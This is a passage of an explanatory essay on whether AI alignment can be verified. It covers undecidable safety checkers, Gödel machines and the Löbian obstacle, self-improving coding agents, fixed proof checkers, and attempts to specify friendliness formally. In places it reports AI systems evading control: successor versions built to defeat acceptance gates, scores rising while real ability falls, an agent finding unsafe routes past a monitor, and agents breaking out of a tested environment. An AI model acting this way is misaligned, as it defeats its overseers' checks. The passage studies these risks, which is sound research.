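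Designers choose the modification rule as well as the first program. Suppose the thermostat rewrites itself every day, moving its cutoff halfway to 21 °C, from 22 °C to 21.5 °C, then to 21.25 °C and so on. Its behaviour never stops changing, but no version has a cutoff above 22 °C, so the original proof covers them all. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* acknowledges that its theorem may not apply if designers allow only a fixed set of modifications, which would reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement.

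A machine could be restricted to accepting a successor only with a checked proof. It might still be unable to prove what it needs to about a successor as capable as itself, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem.

The paper also argues that any supervisor able to audit a general AI must be a general AI too, which then needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, but a proof checker does not, and it can be less clever than the system that found the proof.

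### Rules that need finite evidence

Pérez-Acle imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, which decides from the code alone whether each may run. The gatekeeper has a rulebook of allowed programs and another of forbidden ones. Every program in either rulebook must have a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle asks whether such rulebooks can be complete for three simple rules.

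| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program received | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The gatekeeper can confirm that a program has opened the safe by recording the step at which it did so, but no finite record can show that a program never will. Leaks are harder to confirm than forbidden operations because the outputs of two runs may differ now but match later if one run is merely slower. Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record of events settles it. For example, evidence can confirm that a program writes an entry in a log before acting, but not that it never acts without permission.

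Every sound rulebook misses infinitely many safe programs, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct one of them. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound rulebook cannot contain such a certificate, so the program searches forever and does no harm. It is only slightly longer than the program that checks the rulebook's certificates. Anyone who knows the rulebook is sound can prove the program safe, much as someone who trusts A can solve the puzzle that A cannot.

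The theorem applies when programs can express any computation and run without a time limit, the rule concerns visible behaviour, and every verdict needs checkable evidence. It doesn't prevent the gatekeeper from certifying a well-chosen program, or every program of a simple recognisable form. For example, programs that only load a number and return it are easy to approve under all three rules.

A time limit makes each rule decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program for the whole period. But no checker that is always right can always be much faster than running the program. Pérez-Acle shows this by building a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any early verdict is wrong. For the same reason, the finite memory of real computers does little to help a universal checker. A machine with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible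 states, and a checker that was right about every program of that size would need roughly that many steps in the worst case. A particular program may be far easier to check, as the thermostat was.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, also claims a limit on certifying single actions. Hasan measures the complexity of a record of a system's input, output and policy by the length of the shortest program that prints it. The theorem shows that, once n is large enough, a fixed verifier cannot prove both that a record complies with the policy and that its complexity exceeds n. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that such a verifier cannot prove the complexity part even by itself, so the theorem places no limit on proving compliance alone. It therefore does not support Hasan's claim that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above a given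 complexity. If the policy is that a heater must be off at 22 °C or above, a verifier needs to check only the temperature reading and the switch, however complex the rest of the record is.

### The cost of avoiding the theorems

A checker can avoid undecidability by rejecting some safe programs. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that a harm-checker must make errors, but all of its errors can be false alarms. Linux uses such a checker for eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run inside its core. The checker admits only extensions that it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

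Pérez-Acle measured the loss for very small programs. A crude test that rejected any program containing a forbidden instruction, even if the instruction never ran, admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and only 47.3% of those with five. For the rule about secrets, the crude test admitted 35.3% and 10.9%, respectively. The crudeness of the tests caused these losses, since models this small can be classified exactly. Better methods reached a verdict about the forbidden operation for 98.2% of the 483,641 programs with one to four instructions, and made no mistakes. These figures are not a basis for estimating how many safe designs a checker would reject among large AI systems.

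The loss matters less to someone building one machine than to someone who has to judge everyone's programs. A builder can discard every design that lacks a proof without losing anything important, provided a good design remains. These theorems do not settle whether any remaining design would be superintelligent.

For a self-improving machine, the loss can recur at every step. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies an automatic gate that decides whether a proposed new version should replace the current one. It proves that no gate which always reaches a decision can accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. The counterexample is a new version that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. Adding randomness or hiding the gate's code does not restore the guarantee. A gate that requires a checked proof never accepts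 a false improvement, but it misses infinitely many real ones. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that must always return an answer.

A gate could rely on statistics instead of proof. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for such a gate. The chances of accepting an unsafe change must add up to a finite total over all steps, while the chances of accepting a good one must add up without limit. For example, a gate would meet both conditions if its chance at step n were 1/n² for an unsafe change and 1/n for a good one. A gate that becomes too strict meets the first condition but fails the second, and the machine eventually stops improving.

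The gate can also check something easier than genuine improvement, such as scores on a test with a time limit. Moser and colleagues show that it can judge these scores without error if it considers a finite number of candidates. But a machine's score can rise even as it loses the ability to solve some tasks. Suppose a machine can solve all ten tasks in a test, but too slowly for any to count. Each update makes it fast enough at one task to count but unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate judged every score correctly, and the loss would show only if someone ran the test again with a longer time limit.

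## Whether a proof can survive self-modification

The Gödel machine is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referring formulas inspired the design. It comes close to the machine that Yampolskiy and Fox later asked for, in which every generation proves its upgrades safe. Ten years after Schmidhuber published it, researchers at MIRI found that a machine of this kind has difficulty approving a successor that reasons the way it does.

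### The Gödel machine

The machine in Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's starting code, and what the designers know or assume about the environment. The axioms also define a utility function, a formula that scores how well the machine's future goes and accounts for the resources its own computing uses.

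The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof of a "target theorem", which states that running the replacement now has a higher expected utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search. Once the searcher finds both, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite almost everything in memory, including the searcher.

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that if the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't lead to a contradiction, every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one. This follows because "searching on" already includes every replacement the searcher might find later, so a rewrite that beats searching on also beats waiting for the others.

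The theorem is weaker than the word "optimal" suggests. The machine may never rewrite itself, because it ignores every improvement whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much with such improvements either, but engineers routinely adopt changes based on tests. The proof search can also be hopelessly slow, because it gives less time to longer proof-writing programs. With ten possible instructions, a 20-instruction program gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time.

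The theorem also does not show that the machine is safe, because it holds for any utility function, including one that rewards harm, and for any consistent axioms about the environment, including false ones. A Gödel machine controlling the room in the thermostat example would fail to account for the sunny window unless its axioms allowed for it.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be the theory in which a machine does its proofs, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T is sound if everything it proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published this theorem:

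**If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.**

Löb's theorem shows that T can prove the statement in quotation marks only if T can prove P, even though the statement means only that we can rely on a proof of P in T. The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as CONTRARY ran on its own text in Turing's proof. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then P".

1. Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P".
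2. Now reason inside T, and suppose that T proves L. Then T proves what L states, namely "if T proves L, then P". T can also verify its own proof of L, so it proves "T proves L". From these two results T proves P.
3. By the assumption in step 1, P is therefore true. This reasoning inside T has established "if T proves L, then P".
4. That statement is L itself, so T proves L.
5. T can verify this proof as well, so it proves "T proves L". Together with step 3, this gives a proof of P.

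Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where P is "0 = 1". The statement "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that T never proves 0 = 1, or in other words that T is consistent. If T proves this statement, then by Löb's theorem T also proves 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency.

### Why a machine cannot approve its equal

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works out what this means for a self-improving machine. The paper describes an agent with a default action and a clever but untrusted program that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if the program also supplies a valid proof in T that the suggestion does at least as well as the default.

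Suppose a heating controller works this way in the original room without a window. Its default is to switch the heater off. It may follow any other plan for which it has a proof in T that the room stays below 23 °C. An upgrade becomes available that obeys the same rule but is much better at finding plans. Before installing it, the controller has to prove that the upgraded version will also keep the room below 23 °C. The natural argument has four steps:

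1. The upgraded controller will either switch the heater off or follow a plan that it has proved safe in T.
2. Switching the heater off is safe.
3. If T proves that a plan is safe, then the plan is safe.
4. So whatever the upgraded controller does will be safe.

An engineer who believes T is sound would accept this argument, but the controller can't, because it must prove step 3 in T. By Löb's theorem, T can prove step 3 for a particular plan only if it proves that plan safe. Since step 3 covers every plan, T would have to prove every plan safe, including unsafe ones such as leaving the heater on all night. A sound theory can't do that, so the controller has to reject a good upgrade. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

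The controller can handle a plan whose proof it can examine now, but the upgrade is meant to find plans that the present version can't. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on this situation, which they call Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that could predict a smarter successor's every action would already be as smart as the successor, so an agent has to reason about a smarter successor in general terms. Step 3 is a general statement of this kind.

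A controller that refuses all upgrades still faces the problem, because in the model that Fallenstein and Soares use, an agent that leaves its code unchanged is also choosing its successor. The controller therefore can't prove by this argument that an identical controller will be safe tomorrow.

The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, which can't prove that a successor with the same axioms is consistent. It also can't prove in general that rewriting itself now is strictly better than continuing to search. If its axioms were inconsistent, a later search could "prove" anything and might happen to adopt the best possible program, and the machine can't rule this out.

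Some rewrites avoid the difficulty. Schmidhuber imagines a world in which pressing a lever brings the maximum reward at every step, while the machine's starting program wastes time on a long set-up. Every step of delay permanently loses reward, so the machine can prove that it should start pressing, whatever its later proofs might lead to. He also expects it to be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. This proof seems harder, because finding later rewrites sooner helps only if those rewrites are good, and the machine would need to trust the proofs behind them.

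### What happens if the machine simply trusts itself

Designers could add step 3 to T as an axiom that covers T's own proofs. The resulting theory is inconsistent by Gödel's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares's procrastination paradox is an example of the bad decisions it permits.

An agent wants someone to press a button but does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. It reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed later. Since the button would get pressed in both cases, the agent concludes that it is fine to do nothing now. It reasons the same way at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button.

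The informal argument requires only that the agent trust its later reasoning enough, so machines that don't use formal proofs are also at risk. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed replacing proofs with probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but their proposal led to nearly the same paradox. An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids the paradox because it can't find the proof that would let it put off acting, so it presses the button by default. Any way round the obstacle must therefore give the machine enough trust to accept good successors, but not so much that it puts off acting for ever.

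### Successors with weaker theories

Löb's theorem does not stop a theory from proving that a weaker one is sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft, which introduced the name "tiling agents", uses this to build a series of theories. T₀ is ZFC. T₁ is T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. A machine that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. After seven such rewrites the machine is using T₀, and the argument will not justify an eighth.

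This limit is less severe than it looks, although Fallenstein and Soares find it unsatisfying. A program can store the number n and generate the axioms of Tₙ from it, so its designers could start with a number a hundred digits long. At a billion approvals a second, the machine would take at least 10⁹⁰ seconds to run out of approvals. The decline in strength would matter little for most engineering, since even T₀ is strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics.

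The series has other drawbacks. Its designers have to believe all of the theories, not just ZFC. The usual argument that the theories are consistent assumes a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of infinite set whose existence ZFC can't prove. A machine can also approve only machines with weaker theories, so two machines at the same level can't approve each other, and a machine that delegates work to a copy of itself has to give the copy a weaker theory.

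### Ways of keeping the theory's strength

In 2013 Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each one proves that the next is reliable about certain statements. A machine that moves along this sequence can justify an unlimited number of rewrites. The statements claim that something holds in every case, where a computer can check each case, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" for every t. Many safety properties have this form, but "the button eventually gets pressed" does not, so the theories do not justify the trust that the procrastinating agent relied on.

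The 2013 draft also describes a method called parametric polymorphism, in which every generation uses the same theory. The theory contains a symbol, κ, for an unspecified whole number. Its axioms state that if κ is above zero and the theory proves something about κ, then the same thing is true of κ − 1.

For the heating controller, the statement to prove at every upgrade could be "the room stays below 23 °C for the next κ minutes". Suppose the controller plans to hand over to a successor after one minute. The successor will have a proof that the room stays cool for κ minutes, but the present controller may conclude from this only that the room stays cool for κ − 1 minutes after the handover. The controller proves the first minute safe by itself, which completes the κ minutes it had to cover. The successor can repeat the argument for its own successor.

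This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the theory can't prove that κ is above zero. Its theorems are true whichever number κ stands for, so people outside the system can conclude that the room stays cool for any number of minutes, though the controller itself can't. The method also works only for goals that designers can express with a time limit of this kind.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, a 2013 response to the draft, describes these constructions as letting each agent in an endless series justify activating the next, while the agents' deductive power never falls below a chosen level. Neither construction lets a machine prove outright that its own theory is sound.

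MIRI then tried the idea in HOL4, a proof assistant (a program that helps people write proofs and checks them). In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used HOL4 to implement the principle "if φ is provable, then φ". They built a mathematical model of HOL's logic inside HOL and showed how to make φ mean the same thing inside the model and outside it. Everything the logic proves is true in the model, so if φ is provable, it is true outside the model as well.

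The construction assumes the existence of a large cardinal, an infinite set that the standard axioms can't prove exists. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Kumar had already shown how to get a model of HOL from a model of set theory, and the new work obtained the model of set theory from a simpler axiom. This implements one step in the series from T₇ to T₀, since HOL with the extra assumption can prove that HOL without it is sound. Fallenstein and Kumar also implemented model polymorphism, a technique related to the one with κ, but it needs an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

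Another approach changes the rules of the logic. Löb's theorem is derived from three rules, which let T combine its proofs, verify them, and prove in general that it can verify them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include self-referential sentences, and offers two replacements that avoid this. The replacements may be good models of how a rational agent forms beliefs. But provability in ordinary mathematics obeys all three rules, so a machine that acts only on ordinary proofs still faces the obstacle.

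### Probabilities instead of proofs

A machine might not need certainty about its successor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent could then believe that its later conclusions are very likely to be right without having to accept each of them now.

This requires probabilities for mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues introduced a method called logical induction for assigning them. It treats the probability of a statement as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The method sets prices over a series of days so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.

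A logical inductor comes to rely on its own later probabilities. If it learns that on some much later day it will give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it should give the statement about 90% or more today, and the shortfall shrinks towards zero as the days pass. This guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it describes the long run and doesn't limit the error on any given day, so it gives no figure to use in Yudkowsky's compounding argument. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use.

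An agent that trusts its own beliefs may still want to change its decision procedure. Demski and colleagues study this problem for agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses the action that it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. Their main result is that, under certain assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent needs to know that it will keep choosing by the same rule, but not what it will choose.

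The assumptions are strong:

- The world rewards or punishes the agent for what it does, not for how it thinks.
- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation and can't set off further modifications.
- The agent expects its later choice to turn out at least as well as the best option it can evaluate now. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.
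- The agent's separate choices do not need to be coordinated in ways that it could get wrong.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, relaxes the assumption about chess moves. If the agent's estimate is wrong by at most ε, no self-modification can look better than the alternatives by more than ε. The error still has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all modifications at once.

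Demski and colleagues present their theorems as sketches and call the results they hope for next "still woefully unrealistic". Logical induction doesn't yet support a suitable version of their decision theory, partly because a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Even a finished theorem would cover only part of what the friendliness proposal needs. An agent with no wish to change itself keeps harmful goals as reliably as good ones. The theorem also wouldn't show that the agent can recognise a good upgrade, which a self-improving machine has to do. Demski and colleagues suspect that some limits will remain in any realistic theorem about agents that learn, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

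### Tests instead of proofs

The best-known working descendant of the Gödel machine drops the requirement for a proof and instead makes each change first, then measures the result. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which describes the system, argues that proving most changes to an AI system beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, a tool for running tests may help one language model and confuse another.

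The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The model stays fixed. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. This agent studies records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and edits its code to add it. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

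Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of problems in real software projects, and 80 on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also tested the best agents with language models and benchmarks that had not been used to develop them. The scores date from 2025 and come from models now long out of date, so they are useful mainly for comparing each agent with its starting point.

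| Test | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, by the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, by the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The changes included more precise file editing and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best. When the original agent did all the editing, the gains soon tapered off, so the improved agents were better at improving agents. The archive also mattered, because the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored worse than their parents, in rounds 4 and 56. A Gödel machine, which accepts only changes that it can prove worthwhile, might well have rejected both and missed their descendants.

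These tests could not show a risk anywhere near as low as Yudkowsky's argument requires. The most promising SWE-bench agents were tested on 200 tasks. Even if an agent solved them all, we could conclude at 95% confidence only that it fails fewer than about 1.5% of such tasks. The tasks also measure programming ability, not goals. Moser and colleagues proved that a bounded test score can rise with every update while true performance falls. Zhang and colleagues recognise that optimising for a benchmark could amplify faults that the benchmark does not measure. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, recorded every change, and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

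Later systems have extended the design. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that an agent's benchmark score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do, so their system judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a task.

The Darwin Gödel Machine had a fixed, hand-written procedure for turning test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure part of the code the agent may edit. The new system matched the earlier one's gains on Polyglot and also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. It added a persistent memory and a way to track its own performance. When the researchers moved the evolved agents to grading mathematical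 solutions, nearly all the benefit came from the part that improves other agents.

Each agent could rewrite its methods but not the rules for scoring. The language models also stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parents in the main experiments. The researchers state that they have not yet shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

### Keeping a fixed checker

A self-improving system that has to produce proofs could also leave its proof checker unchanged. Suppose the heating controller may rewrite everything except a small checker, which sits between the controller and the heater and blocks any plan that lacks a valid proof in T that it is safe. An upgrade then needs only a proof that it leaves the checker in place and sends every plan through it, rather than a proof that its future plans will be safe. Löb's theorem does not prevent the simpler proof. The engineers, who believe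 that T is sound, can conclude that every plan the heater receives will be safe.

This is a good answer to the logical problem. The engineers still have to trust T without proving it sound, but any proof requires that kind of trust. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* points out that if trusting a reasoner meant proving that its conclusions will be true, a person building an AI would face the same obstacle as an AI building its successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* also considers restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest a similar approach for systems without proofs, in which a part that cannot be modified can evaluate and halt the rest.

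A fixed checker does not have to limit the machine's intelligence much, because the program that searches for plans and proofs can still improve. The system can also remain self-contained, because the checker can be part of the machine as long as the machine can't alter it. Keeping the checker out of reach is harder in practice than in a design, as OpenAI found when its agents broke out of a tested environment in July 2026.

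The Löbian obstacle returns if the controller is to build a second controller in another house. The checker will require a proof that this plan is safe, and the second controller will act on proofs in T that nobody has seen yet. The engineers can avoid this by adding a rule that the machine may build another machine only if the new one has the same checker and sends every plan through it. They can then prove from outside that the whole series obeys the rule. But the checker must then establish that a physical machine in another house will contain a working copy of itself, which is a claim about the world as well as about code.

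The greater problem is that the checker's specification and model of the world also stay fixed. If a builder adds a large window to the room, the old checker will keep approving plans that overheat the room. The controller may detect the sun's effect and propose a correction to the model, but no proof in T can show that the new model matches the room better than the old one. Either people decide whether to accept the correction, in which case the system depends on them and is no longer self-contained, or the machine decides, in which case it can change what its proofs mean without changing the checker.

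## Whether friendliness can be written as a specification

Researchers have written formal goals that refer to what people would want, but nobody has shown that any of them captures friendliness. No proof could show this, because a proof can only show that a system meets its specification.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A small error in translation can make a false claim provable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test of AI programs that translate informal mathematics into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The testers gave one program the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The program translated x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a theorem that Lean could correctly accept.

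People make similar mistakes when they write specifications. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a benchmark of small programming tasks. Each task has a plain-language description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean. Three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, wrote their own specifications from the descriptions and tried to prove them equivalent to the references, or explained why they thought a task was impossible. The audit found 80 of the 161 reference specifications arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

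In 48 of the 80, the author had used Lean incorrectly. Fifteen specifications joined a condition to a requirement with "and" where they needed "if ... then". An engineer making this mistake with the thermostat would mean "if the reading is 22 °C or above, the heater is off" but write "the reading is 22 °C or above and the heater is off". No thermostat can guarantee that, because it can't stop a room from being cold. In other cases the author had misread the task.

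Attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty specifications. The Claude-based agent wrote programs that provably met 34 of the others. Comparing two specifications caught more errors, but CLEVER's equivalence test also passes a pair of specifications when no program can satisfy either one, which happened twice.

AI agents are already good at writing specifications for small tasks. The Claude-based agent wrote an acceptable specification for 98.8% of the tasks, by its own judgement and after the auditors inspected its work. But 13 tasks had descriptions with more than one reasonable reading, and an agent can't tell which one the writer meant by being skilled with Lean.

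Translation is less reliable for the plans of AI agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of agents built on language models. Translations from plain language into a formal planning language are usually well formed, but on a single benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. The review gives its lowest grade of certainty to seven of its nine main claims. Tolmach and Klaus cite a similar gap in mathematics, where 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled but only 60.5% were faithful to the original.

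### "The system never causes a person's death"

In all these studies, experts could compare the formal statement with a fairly clear intention. Each attempt to write an exact ban on causing death permits or forbids the wrong things, even though such a ban sounds clear and is far simpler than friendliness.

Dantas and colleagues define a safety property as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. A plan satisfies the formula if the record of its actions and the resulting states does. The simplest candidate is

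□¬d

where d means "somebody dies" and □¬ means "at no step". This forbids too much, because people die every day whatever the system does, and even a system that does nothing would violate it. It also permits too much. The record ends when the plan ends, so a plan that finishes today may include a poison that takes a week to work.

The specification has to pick out the deaths that the system causes. Engineers could list forbidden acts, such as firing a weapon or releasing a toxin, and prove that the system never performs them, but it could still kill people by cutting the power to a hospital. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked 94% of an agent's unsafe actions, but the agent found other unsafe routes. As a result, in most settings it completed fewer than 5% of its tasks both safely and correctly.

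A broader rule could forbid any action that contributes, even indirectly, to a death. That would rule out delivering a parcel, because the delivery might delay a van that later hits a cyclist.

**Counterfactual.** We usually think that an action caused a death if the person would otherwise have lived. Let D(a) be 1 if a given person dies after the system takes action a, and 0 if not, and let D(idle) be the same for a system that does nothing. The rule then forbids any action for which

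D(a) = 1 and D(idle) = 0

This compares two courses of events, only one of which happens, so a formula about a single record can't express it. The verifier therefore needs a model of what would have happened otherwise.

The rule also has a serious gap, because it permits the system to kill anybody. Everybody dies eventually, so D(idle) is 1 for everyone.

Counting only deaths before a deadline does not fix a rule against causing deaths. With a one-year deadline, the rule permits a poison that takes thirteen months to work, and it permits killing anyone who had less than a year to live. A longer deadline makes the second problem worse. If the deadline is 150 years away, the rule permits killing everyone now alive, because they would all have died by then anyway.

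If engineers dropped the deadline and forbade the system from shortening anyone's life, it could do almost nothing in a busy city, because almost any action there changes when and where people cross roads, and so eventually who dies in an accident. The rule would forbid a vaccination campaign that saves thousands if one person dies on the way to the clinic. It would also fail to protect people who exist only because of the system's actions, since there is no lifespan they would otherwise have had.

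The rule has two more gaps, whichever way it measures time. If two copies of a system poison the same person at the same moment, the person would have been poisoned without either copy's action, so the rule permits both. What the rule permits also depends on what "idle" means. Suppose the system runs a patient's ventilator. If an idle system would leave the ventilator off, the patient would have died anyway, so the rule lets the system switch it off. The rule also lets a system that has begun to do harm continue if being idle means carrying on as before.

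**Probability threshold.** Nobody can predict individual deaths with certainty, so a practical rule has to refer to risk. A bounded-harm specification caps the extra risk relative to doing nothing:

P(death | a) ≤ P(death | idle) + ε

Here both probabilities are for one person over a fixed period, and ε is the largest increase allowed. This cap handles surgery better than the earlier rules do. If a patient has a 50% chance of dying without an operation and a 5% chance with it, the cap permits the operation. A ban on shortening any life would forbid it if even one patient who would have survived without the operation died during surgery.

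The size of ε is hard to choose. Even if it were one in a million, a single action that raised everyone's risk by that much would kill about 8,000 of the world's roughly eight billion people. Engineers could cap the expected total number of deaths instead, but then the system could kill one person whenever doing so saved two.

Doing good also lets the system do harm without violating its specification. It could operate on patients who face a 50% risk and then deliberately kill four in ten of them. Their overall risk would be at most 45%, which is still lower than if the system had done nothing. Comparing each action with the best available treatment would rule this out, but the system would then violate its specification whenever it gave a patient anything less than the best treatment.

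A bounded-harm specification can still be useful in a narrow setting, where engineers can agree on the time period, the people at risk and what counts as doing nothing. It does not define friendliness, because death is only one kind of harm, and a system could reduce everyone's risk of dying by locking them up.

### Goals defined by an idealised human process

Adding rules for liberty, pain and everything else people care about would bring similar difficulties. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* argues that human values are complex and hard to specify, and recommends theories of ideal preference, which refer to what people would want under better conditions. Designers would then define a process for working out what people value instead of listing the values.

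The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky imagines a man, Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to act on humanity's volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together.

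The system would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is.
- **Muddle** is how far the person's wishes contradict each other.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today.

A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The system would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the extrapolation became too chaotic, the system would call a programmer or shut down.

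Yudkowsky's definition of coherent extrapolated volition is too imprecise to serve as a specification for a proof. He presents it "in poetic terms", calls his three measures ad hoc, and describes the procedure for deriving a volition from knowledge of a brain only as "something complicated". He thought writing it as an ordinary computer program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless" and expected a generally intelligent AI to learn it. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the goal only to builders who are extremely confident that they can align a machine with complicated targets.

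Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a goal precisely. His definition starts with a mathematical model of a particular person's brain, places the modelled person in an imagined environment with enormous computing resources and centuries to reflect, and adopts the values that the person finally settles on. The definition is exact in that a program could compute the result if it ran for long enough, although no real computer could finish. Christiano believed it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restriction, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

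*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the proposal assumes consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, apparently because this is the easiest ethical theory to give to an optimising machine. A second, practical difficulty is that an AI might become able to acquire power before it could reason reliably about what an imagined person would decide after centuries of thought.

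The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, is a later attempt to pick out a real person instead of starting from a finished brain model. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, set it out in mathematical notation. It works roughly as follows:

1. A computer stores a very long string of data, called the question, and its user later writes an answer. The string is so distinctive that it identifies this computer and this moment within a mathematical model of the universe.
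2. The goal asks what the user would have answered if the string had contained something else, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.
3. The goal treats the answer as a piece of mathematics. The answer may include further questions to the imagined user, so the reflection can continue over many rounds.
4. The AI takes the action that it expects to score highest.

The hardest part is replacing the string. The definition uses pairs of programs, f and g, where f extracts the string from a complete description of the world and g puts a different string in its place. Simpler and faster pairs get more weight in the result.

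Leake and Persson think they have filled in most of the critical details, but some are still missing. They assume a function that marks genuine answers but don't construct it, and they use a special symbol meaning "maybe define this way" where the formula combines different scorings.

Even a complete formula could identify the wrong goal. Critics of an earlier, informal version pointed out that the imagined user might drop a cup on the keyboard, and the AI would then take the resulting gibberish as its goal. Somebody in the imagined world might also build a hostile AI that takes control of the answer. One reply was to ask a thousand imagined users slightly different questions and discard garbled answers, but a hostile AI might corrupt those answers too.

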